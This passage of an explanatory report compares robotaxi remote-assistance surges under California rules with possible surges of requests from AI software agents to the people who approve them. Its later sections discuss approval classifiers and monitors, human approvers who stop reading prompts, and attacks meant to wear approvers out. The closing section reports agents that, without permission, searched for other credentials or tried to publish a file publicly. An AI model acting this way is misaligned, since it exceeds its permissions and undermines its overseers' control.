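| Direct cars to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes | In force from 1 July 2026 | It covers sending the order, not whether a waiting car can obey |
| Explain to the DMV how the company decides how many responders it needs | Adopted 28 April 2026 | Only if the company's own method does |
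| Report immobilised cars to the DMV | In force 120 days after the DMV's rules took effect | It seems to leave out cars that a responder got moving |
| Report stops of two minutes or more to the Commission | Adopted in 2024 | It records a surge afterwards |

### The 30-second emergency line

The first two requirements come from AB 1777, which California enacted on 27 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). Its duties took effect in July 2026, so they did not apply during the December blackout, when a city staff member spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline.

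The law, as published by FindLaw, requires a company to keep a free telephone line open for emergency officials whenever one of its driverless vehicles is on a public road. Whoever answers must be aware of all the company's vehicles on the road and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Each car also needs a two-way voice device so that a firefighter standing next to it can reach somebody within 30 seconds. San Francisco's fire department supported the bill and called it "critical first steps", according to the Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), the bill's author.

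The 30-second limit has no exception for busy days, so it applies during a surge of calls. Meeting it should not take many people. On 20 December, the city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times in about five hours. Even if each call had taken ten minutes to handle, the calls would have kept about one person busy on average. With five people, fewer than 1 call in 200 would have had to wait, according to the Erlang C formula. Calls bunch together in an emergency, so a careful operator would want a few more than five.

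A fast hotline is therefore little evidence that remote assistance is fast. In the queueing example, a company could answer every official within 30 seconds while hundreds of cars each waited four and a half minutes for a responder. Moving responders to the hotline to meet the limit would make the cars wait longer.

The requirement to be aware of every vehicle could help more in a surge, because someone who can see the whole fleet may notice that fifty cars have stopped for the same reason. But when a company certifies to the DMV that it complies, the DMV's wording mentions awareness only of "the autonomous vehicle", in the singular.

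### Orders to leave an area

AB 1777 also lets emergency officials send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies a place its cars must leave or avoid. The official decides how long the message stays in effect and can extend it.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars already inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. The legal text requires less of the company, which only has to issue the direction within two minutes. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters thought an earlier draft went beyond the statute, and the DMV changed its wording to match the statute.

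The difference matters for a car waiting for a responder's approval, because the car can receive the order in time and still be unable to move. During the Chinatown fire on 20 December, the city sent its first "avoid the area" message at 5:32 PM. Under the 2026 rule, Waymo would have had to direct its fleet by 5:34 PM, two minutes before the first fire unit arrived. That might have kept a car out of Grant Avenue but would have done little for one already stuck there.

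Geofencing also works better for a fire than for a blackout. During a blackout, an order to leave a third of San Francisco would send hundreds of cars through dark junctions, and each crossing could produce another confirmation request.

### How many responders are enough

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires responders ("remote assistants" in the regulations) to have a driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request they handle. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same rules to commercial robotaxi services.

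The provision closest to the surge problem requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many responders must be available at a given time. A company that plans only for ordinary evenings could comply by describing its method accurately. In the queueing example, 46 responders would be enough for a normal evening, but the outage would require about 114 just to keep up. The DMV could object to a weak method because it can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, but the provision gives it no staffing figure to enforce.

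Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must describe what triggers a request for help, the response times, and how the company tests its plans for incidents. A company could use it to show how long cars would wait in a citywide blackout, but the rules don't require that scenario. Companies must state the maximum communication delay between car and responder, but this doesn't include the wait for a free responder.

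The rules deal more directly with lost connections. A company must use a redundant network to monitor its cars and must describe what the cars can do if the link fails. This addresses the kind of failure that cut Cruise off from its fleet in 2022, but it doesn't increase the number of people available to respond when cars ask for help.

Certification could make it harder to add staff during a surge. Only a person certified for a type of request may answer it, so an operator can't put untrained office staff on the queue during a power outage. That restriction seems sensible given the mistake with the school bus in Austin, but it means an operator has to train and certify its reserve staff before an emergency.

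The DMV had a chance to add a capacity requirement after the blackout. Its comment period on one revised draft ended on 18 December 2025, two days before the power failed, but it took comments on another draft from 21 January to 5 February 2026. The section on remote assistants that it adopted in April still has no such requirement.

### Stops that the DMV does not count

The DMV's new measure of stranded cars would miss most of what happened on 20 December. The DMV defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for a responder's advice and then drives off by itself seems to fall outside this definition.

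At most 63 of Waymo's 1,593 stops that day ended in manual retrieval. Even fewer would probably count as immobilisations, because some of the retrieved cars had parked out of traffic. A severe backlog could therefore appear in the DMV's data as a few dozen breakdowns.

The DMV's testing rules require monthly reports with the time and place of each immobilisation. These will be useful for studying cars that need a crew, but the Commission's stoppage events are a better record of cars waiting for answers. Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports, so outsiders can't normally see it.

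### What a breach can cost

Under AB 1777, the DMV may not renew or reinstate a company's permit, or let the company expand the conditions in which its cars may drive, unless the company certifies that it complies. The law doesn't set a fine. Permits for commercial service don't expire, so for an established robotaxi company the certification requirement matters mainly when the company wants to expand or to recover a suspended permit.

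The DMV has stronger powers under its own rules. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit the hours or weather in which they operate, or require a person in each car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury.

Reducing the fleet in one area is the penalty that fits the problem best. In the queueing example, halving the number of cars in the blacked-out city removes nearly all the delay. But the DMV would usually impose such a limit after something had gone wrong, too late to shorten that evening's queue.

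Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Philip Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*) that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a result. That seems right, since notices that led to a smaller fleet would hurt a company far more than the same number of fines. But each notice records one alleged violation, so notices are a poor measure of a failure shared by hundreds of cars.

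A robotaxi company must apply to amend its deployment permit before its cars drive in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or much faster. Adding cars to the same streets doesn't by itself require an amendment, even though doubling a fleet in one city roughly doubles the number of cars that one blackout can affect.

### San Francisco and Waymo before the Commission

The Commission opened its rulemaking on robotaxi passenger services, R.25-08-013, in August 2025, nearly four months before the blackout. In January, it asked the companies how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. It did not ask how many responders were on duty or how many requests they received.

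San Francisco wants the Commission and the DMV to require each operator to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet. Under the proposals that SFMTA filed for the city, operators would have to update their plans as their fleets or service areas grew, consult local agencies about them, and test them in joint tabletop or road exercises. They would also have to give local authorities the number, duration and location of stops on request.

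San Francisco argues that the risk to the whole street network rises with the number of vehicles. It is also planning for emergencies much worse than a power cut, such as an earthquake that breaks gas lines and starts fires, when stranded cars could block evacuation routes. The city has found that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, so it doesn't want to rely on goodwill.

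The city wants stoppage data partly because planners often base exercises on records of real events. The records might show that cars get stuck near a depot close to an important emergency facility. SFMTA asked the Commission to settle the confidentiality question early, because ride-hailing companies have litigated similar claims for more than a decade.

Waymo told the Commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address. It argued that its cars recognise dark traffic signals in most situations and had handled the vast majority of them that day. It had already introduced its alert for sudden rises in requests and its blackout mark. It also pointed to its round-the-clock incident team.

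In the same filing, Waymo did ask the Commission to require notices and passenger consent for rides in cars with driver-assistance features, a rule that would apply to some of its competitors.

Waymo's best argument is that it changed its system within weeks, while a detailed rule about dark traffic signals might have been out of date before it took effect. But its changes mostly address one kind of question, and outsiders can't check how well they work. The city has the better case on capacity, because the trouble began when too many requests arrived together, and the high success rate at dark signals is little evidence that Waymo can handle such a surge.

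The city's proposals could still miss long waits for help, because none sets a response time and officials talking through an emergency around a table wouldn't discover that cars wait four and a half minutes for an answer. A more direct test would send a normal shift of responders the requests that every car in one city might make during a blackout, and measure how long the cars wait. This would be fairer than requiring a fixed ratio of responders to cars, because an operator could pass by adding staff or by making its cars ask for help less often.

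### Backup staff and proof of readiness

Missy Cummings's call for federal rules on backup remote operations addresses capacity more directly. She said in a news report carried by the Cyprus Mail that the purpose of remote staff is to be there when the system doesn't respond as it should. If they are all busy in a crisis, the cars lose that help when they need it most.

Another good reason for a federal rule is that Waymo's responders serve every city from one pool, so California can't judge how many are available to San Francisco without knowing what might happen in Texas on the same evening. The rule would still have to specify how large an emergency the backup must cover. Companies can afford backup for a blackout in one district, but a major earthquake could require more people than any company would keep ready.

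Cummings and Koopman want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, which would close the gap in California's system. Koopman added that when a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake.

Mayor Daniel Lurie made a similar request to the state's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, a few weeks after the jam on 4 July 2026. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote, according to KQED. He wants companies to prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy their cars. Lurie has championed the industry, which may give his criticism more weight, but he has little authority to set standards, even in his own city. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches. Those events are evidence about crowds, but not about sudden failures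 such as a blackout.

A federal regulator also rejected the idea that such situations are too unusual to plan for. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) quotes the regulator's July letter: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'." This weakens Waymo's description of the blackout as novel. But the quoted sentence is about how often cars will meet emergencies, and it does not require any company to have enough people to answer when many cars meet one at the same time.

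## Whether AI software agents can produce the same surge

A shared fault could make thousands of AI software agents ask for help at once, whether they write code, answer customers or process invoices. There is no known public account of such a surge overwhelming the people who handle the requests, but public records are incomplete, and companies have little reason to publish how long their internal queues get.

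The severity of a surge would depend mostly on who receives the agents' questions. If a company sends them all to a central team, a queue forms, as it did with the robotaxis. If each agent asks the person who started it, there is no shared queue, but the fault interrupts many people at once.

### Faults that thousands of agents can share

The common causes are mostly routine events in office computing:

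| Common cause | Why many agents meet it together | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Expired credential | Many agents use the same password or digital key | Renew it, and check that the agents should still have access |
| Changed interface | Another company alters the commands its software accepts, so the agents' old commands fail | Update the agents' tools |
| Cloud or model outage | The agents rely on one provider | Wait, or switch providers |
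| New model version | Every agent starts asking at different points on the same day | Answer the extra questions, or go back to the old version |
| Stricter permission rule | Actions that went through on Monday need approval on Tuesday | Approve them, or change the rule |

The coding tool Cursor uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to check an agent's riskier actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, while some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The two percentages may not cover quite the same actions, but they suggest that the choice of permission rule can change the number of blocked actions about tenfold.

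Most blocks don't reach a person, because the agent gets an explanation and tries something safer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a similar classifier in its "auto mode". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If a classifier blocks each action independently, the chance that three given actions in a row are all blocked is about 1 in 16,000 at a 4% block rate and about 1 in 16 at a 40% rate. Tightening one rule could therefore return a large part of a fleet to manual approval on the same morning. Real blocks come in clusters because an agent often tries something similar after a refusal, so the 1 in 16,000 figure is probably too low.

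### One expired credential and a central team

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that share one credential for its customer database. The credential expires overnight. Each agent that then tries to use the database stops and sends a blocking request to a central team of 50 responders. A responder needs three minutes to open each request, see what the agent was doing and restore its access.

If the responders answer every request separately, they need:

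10,000 × 3 / 50 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours

The average agent waits about five hours. If the agents all run into the fault over the course of an hour, requests arrive at 167 a minute, ten times as fast as the team can answer them. About 9,000 requests are still unanswered at the end of the hour.

An engineer who notices that the requests all contain the same error can renew the credential once. Suppose this takes 20 minutes and lets 95% of the agents continue. The other 500 may have stopped halfway through a change or have a second problem. If the responders need another half hour for them, the surge ends after 50 minutes.

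A grouped answer suits this fault better than a dark junction, because the credential has either expired for every agent or for none. Software that many companies may have anyway could do the grouping. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an unsure agent sends its request to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents and decides whether to involve a person. If thousands of agents reported the same error, the orchestrator could send a person a single question.

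The single answer could still be badly wrong. A credential may stop working because an administrator revoked it, perhaps after somebody stole it. An engineer who mistook this for a routine expiry would give 10,000 agents back the access that a colleague had removed. Restarting all the agents in the same second could also overload the database. Releasing them over ten minutes would limit the restarts to about 17 a second.

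A company can also reduce the load by pausing agents whose work isn't urgent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, suggests doing this or adding reviewers when requests exceed the reviewers' capacity. It also suggests tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a flood of requests should automatically narrow what the agents may do or bring in a second approver. Narrower limits could slow the flood, provided the agents don't respond by asking for more exceptions. A second approver would double the work for each request, from 10 hours to 20 in total in the example. The extra work might be worthwhile if the flood looked like an attack, but not if an expired password had caused it.

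### When each agent asks its own user

Coding agents such as Claude Code normally ask the person using them for help. If the same 10,000 agents belonged to 2,000 people with five each, and each question took three minutes, each person would finish in 15 minutes. The total work would still be 500 hours, but 2,000 people would share it, and no one's agents would have to wait behind another person's.

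Someone who runs 40 agents would need two hours, though, and would have a small queue of their own. The arrangement also relies on people being at their desks. Agents left running overnight would wait until morning, while a central team with a night shift could deal with them sooner.

If only an administrator can renew the credential, all 2,000 people may report the fault to the help desk, and a central queue could form again there. A help desk with 50 staff who spend three minutes on each report would need two hours to answer them all, unless the staff recognised that the reports were about the same fault.

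Anthropic's *Error reference* lists several faults of this kind in Claude Code. For example, an administrator can turn off scheduled runs for a whole organisation, and no user can override that. An organisation can also run out of prepaid credit. In both cases every affected user sees an error, but most can only contact whoever manages the account.

### How many agents run, and how often they ask

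The largest published number of agents comes from Anthropic, which had about 30,000 doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If they all hit the same fault and sent their questions to the 50 responders in the example, answering each one separately would take 30 hours.

Software does nearly all the checking on that platform. An automated monitor examines every action before it runs. It blocked about 1 in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions analysed for August, or around 21,000 in the month and 700 a day. A second system looks at the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach people.

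A handful of people can handle what the automated review leaves over from 30,000 agents, as long as that review works. If it failed and every flagged transcript went to a person, the reviewers would have 2,000 times as many to read. A database that depends on its cache has the same weakness. Nothing suggests that Anthropic would send all the transcripts to people, and because this review happens after the fact, the agents wouldn't have to wait for it. The figures are Anthropic's own. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

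Outside the company, people are involved more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls from customers who had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

The same study used Claude to sort the reasons why Claude Code stops by itself, so the shares are approximate. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. These shares suggest that better automated approval would do little to change the credential example, because a classifier can judge whether a command is safe but can't replace an expired password.

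Agents seem to be interrupting people less over time. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7% of Cursor chats under the new classifier interrupt the user even once.

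None of these figures measures questions per agent per hour, which is a required input for the queueing model. They are also averages over ordinary use, so they are a poor guide to a day when a shared tool breaks.

Code review, where engineers check changes before they go into a product, is already a central queue for agents' work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the main constraint inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code. This is a lasting shortage of reviewers rather than a correlated surge, but it would leave little spare capacity if a surge came. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a fleet of agents can keep raising its output until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the checks.

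### Approving out of habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read some requests much more closely than others.

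An experiment by the company gives better evidence of carelessness. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

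Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destroyed file wouldn't hurt them, so they may have been less careful than with their own code. But the decline during a session is harder to dismiss, and it is the finding that matters most for a surge.

Each responder in the credential example answers 200 requests, 150 of them after the fiftieth. If their attention fell as the testers' did, most dangerous requests among the 10,000 would get through. Trained responders with no other work might perform better, but nobody appears to have tested them this way.

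An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear out human approvers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Someone who could trigger thousands of dull questions could hide one harmful request among them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that every request draws on. It finds that safety is highest when agents send people only some of their risky actions, and that a guard that asks more often can lead to a worse outcome than one that asks less. This supports grouping the credential requests even if the company could answer them one at a time.

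Replacing the person with a classifier is also risky. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that people stop reading constant prompts, but notes that Anthropic's classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If thousands of agents share one classifier, those misses could be correlated too.

### What happened when the models went down

Anthropic's services had several outages in 2026 that affected many agents together:

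- On 4 February, errors hit the company's apps, Claude Code and the interface that other companies' software uses, all for 35 minutes, as recorded in Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026).
- On 3 June, automated code reviews, security reviews and scheduled runs worked poorly for 3.4 hours, according to IsDown's *Issue affecting some Claude Code services* (2026).
- On 23 June, TechRadar (2026) reported errors across all Claude models, with user reports of trouble in Claude Code as well.
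- On 28 August, a fault at a cloud provider stopped some agent sessions from starting and disconnected others in the middle of a task. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026) put the duration at about three hours.

None of these accounts mentions a surge of questions to people, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a provider's status page describes its servers and wouldn't normally cover a queue in a customer's office. There is also good reason to expect few questions, since an agent needs its model to work out what to ask. A model outage therefore tends to prevent agents from asking for help, just as the lost connection prevented Cruise's cars from asking.

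What the user sees comes from the ordinary program around the model. Claude Code responds to different faults in different ways, as Anthropic documents:

| Fault | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Model overloaded | Retries up to 10 times, then shows the user an error |
| Login expired or revoked | Tells the user to log in again |
| Approval classifier overloaded | Holds back the action and usually retries it, while reading and editing files in the project continue |
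| Conversation too long for the classifier | Asks the user to approve the action, or ends the run if no user is present |

Only the second and fourth of these faults require something from a particular user. Of those two, an expired login is more likely to affect many people at once. During an overload, users can wait or switch to another model, but if thousands switched together, they could overload that model too.

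Retries are also a risk that robotaxis don't seem to have. With 10 retries, one call to the model can become 11. Under Huang and colleagues' rule for metastable failures, a service would then be certain to recover only if its normal load were below one-eleventh of its capacity, or about 9%. Claude Code waits longer before each new attempt, which spreads out the retries and makes the actual increase in load much smaller. The extra load falls on servers, so it could prolong an outage without adding any questions for people.

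An outage that leaves the model running but cuts off something else the agents need should produce more questions. Customer service is probably the closest match to the robotaxi queue, because a customer is waiting and a central team usually takes the cases the agent can't finish. Suppose agents handle 2,000 conversations an hour and pass 10% of them to staff, who spend ten minutes on each. That keeps about 33 people busy. If the order database fails and the agents pass on 60%, the company needs 200 people. Customers might also write in more often because their orders are late.

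The accounts of the 2026 incidents cover model services and coding tools, so they provide no evidence on whether AI software agents can produce the same surge. Failures at large cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft would be a better place to look for a real case.

### What a paused agent holds up

Unlike a stopped robotaxi, which holds up the traffic behind it, most stopped agents don't hold anyone up. The company can often end the agent's session and restart it later. Pulsetic's *Incident #6784*, a copy of Anthropic's status updates, advised doing this for the sessions that broke off on 28 August.

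Some paused agents hold up other work. An agent may have locked a record or file, which prevents other programs from changing it until the agent finishes. If ten agents need a file that a waiting agent has locked, one unanswered question stops 11 agents. The other ten may then ask for help too, which lengthens the queue and can keep files locked for longer, blocking more agents.

Restarting isn't always harmless either. If an agent raising 500 prices stopped after 300, customers would see a mixture of old and new prices until somebody noticed. An agent that stopped just after issuing a refund might issue it again when it restarted, unless the payment system recognised the repeat. Careful engineers can prevent both problems, for example by making all 500 price changes take effect together.

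Deadlines also limit how long a question can wait. *SARC* (2026), a proposed set of rules for governing agents, requires each type of question to have a "reversibility window", the time during which someone can still undo the action. If people can't answer quickly enough to fit that window, the system refuses the action by default. For example, if an agent schedules a payment that the company can cancel for 30 minutes, a responder who reaches the question five hours later can no longer cancel it.

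Refusing by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. It works for an unusual payment but could be the wrong choice for an agent trying to shut off a stolen account. Few actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic estimated the share at 0.8% of tool calls, again using Claude's judgement. If a similar share applied in the credential example, about 80 of the 10,000 requests would involve irreversible actions, and the 50 responders could handle those in five minutes if they could find them in the queue.

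### Agents that stop silently or find another way

Many agents run unattended, and some of them never ask for help. Anthropic says that when auto mode's classifier repeatedly blocks an unattended Claude Code run, the program ends the run because there is no user to ask. A fault that hit thousands of such runs would therefore produce no backlog of requests. People would find out later, when a report was missing or a customer complained, and the surge of requests would then come from those people.

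More worryingly, an agent may work around the fault. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking permission, began searching files and settings for other credentials it could use. In another case at the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user what to do.

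These are individual cases, and Anthropic hasn't published how often agents look for another way in. But an expired credential would give 10,000 agents the same reason to try at once. If 1 in 100 did, that would be 100 agents. In Anthropic's test on 52 real examples of agents overstepping their instructions, the classifier missed 17%. At that rate, it would miss about 17 of the 100.

The central team would get slightly fewer requests that night, so a company that watched only the length of the queue would miss the agents that had caused the most serious problem. To find them, it would have to check which credentials its agents used after the first one expired.
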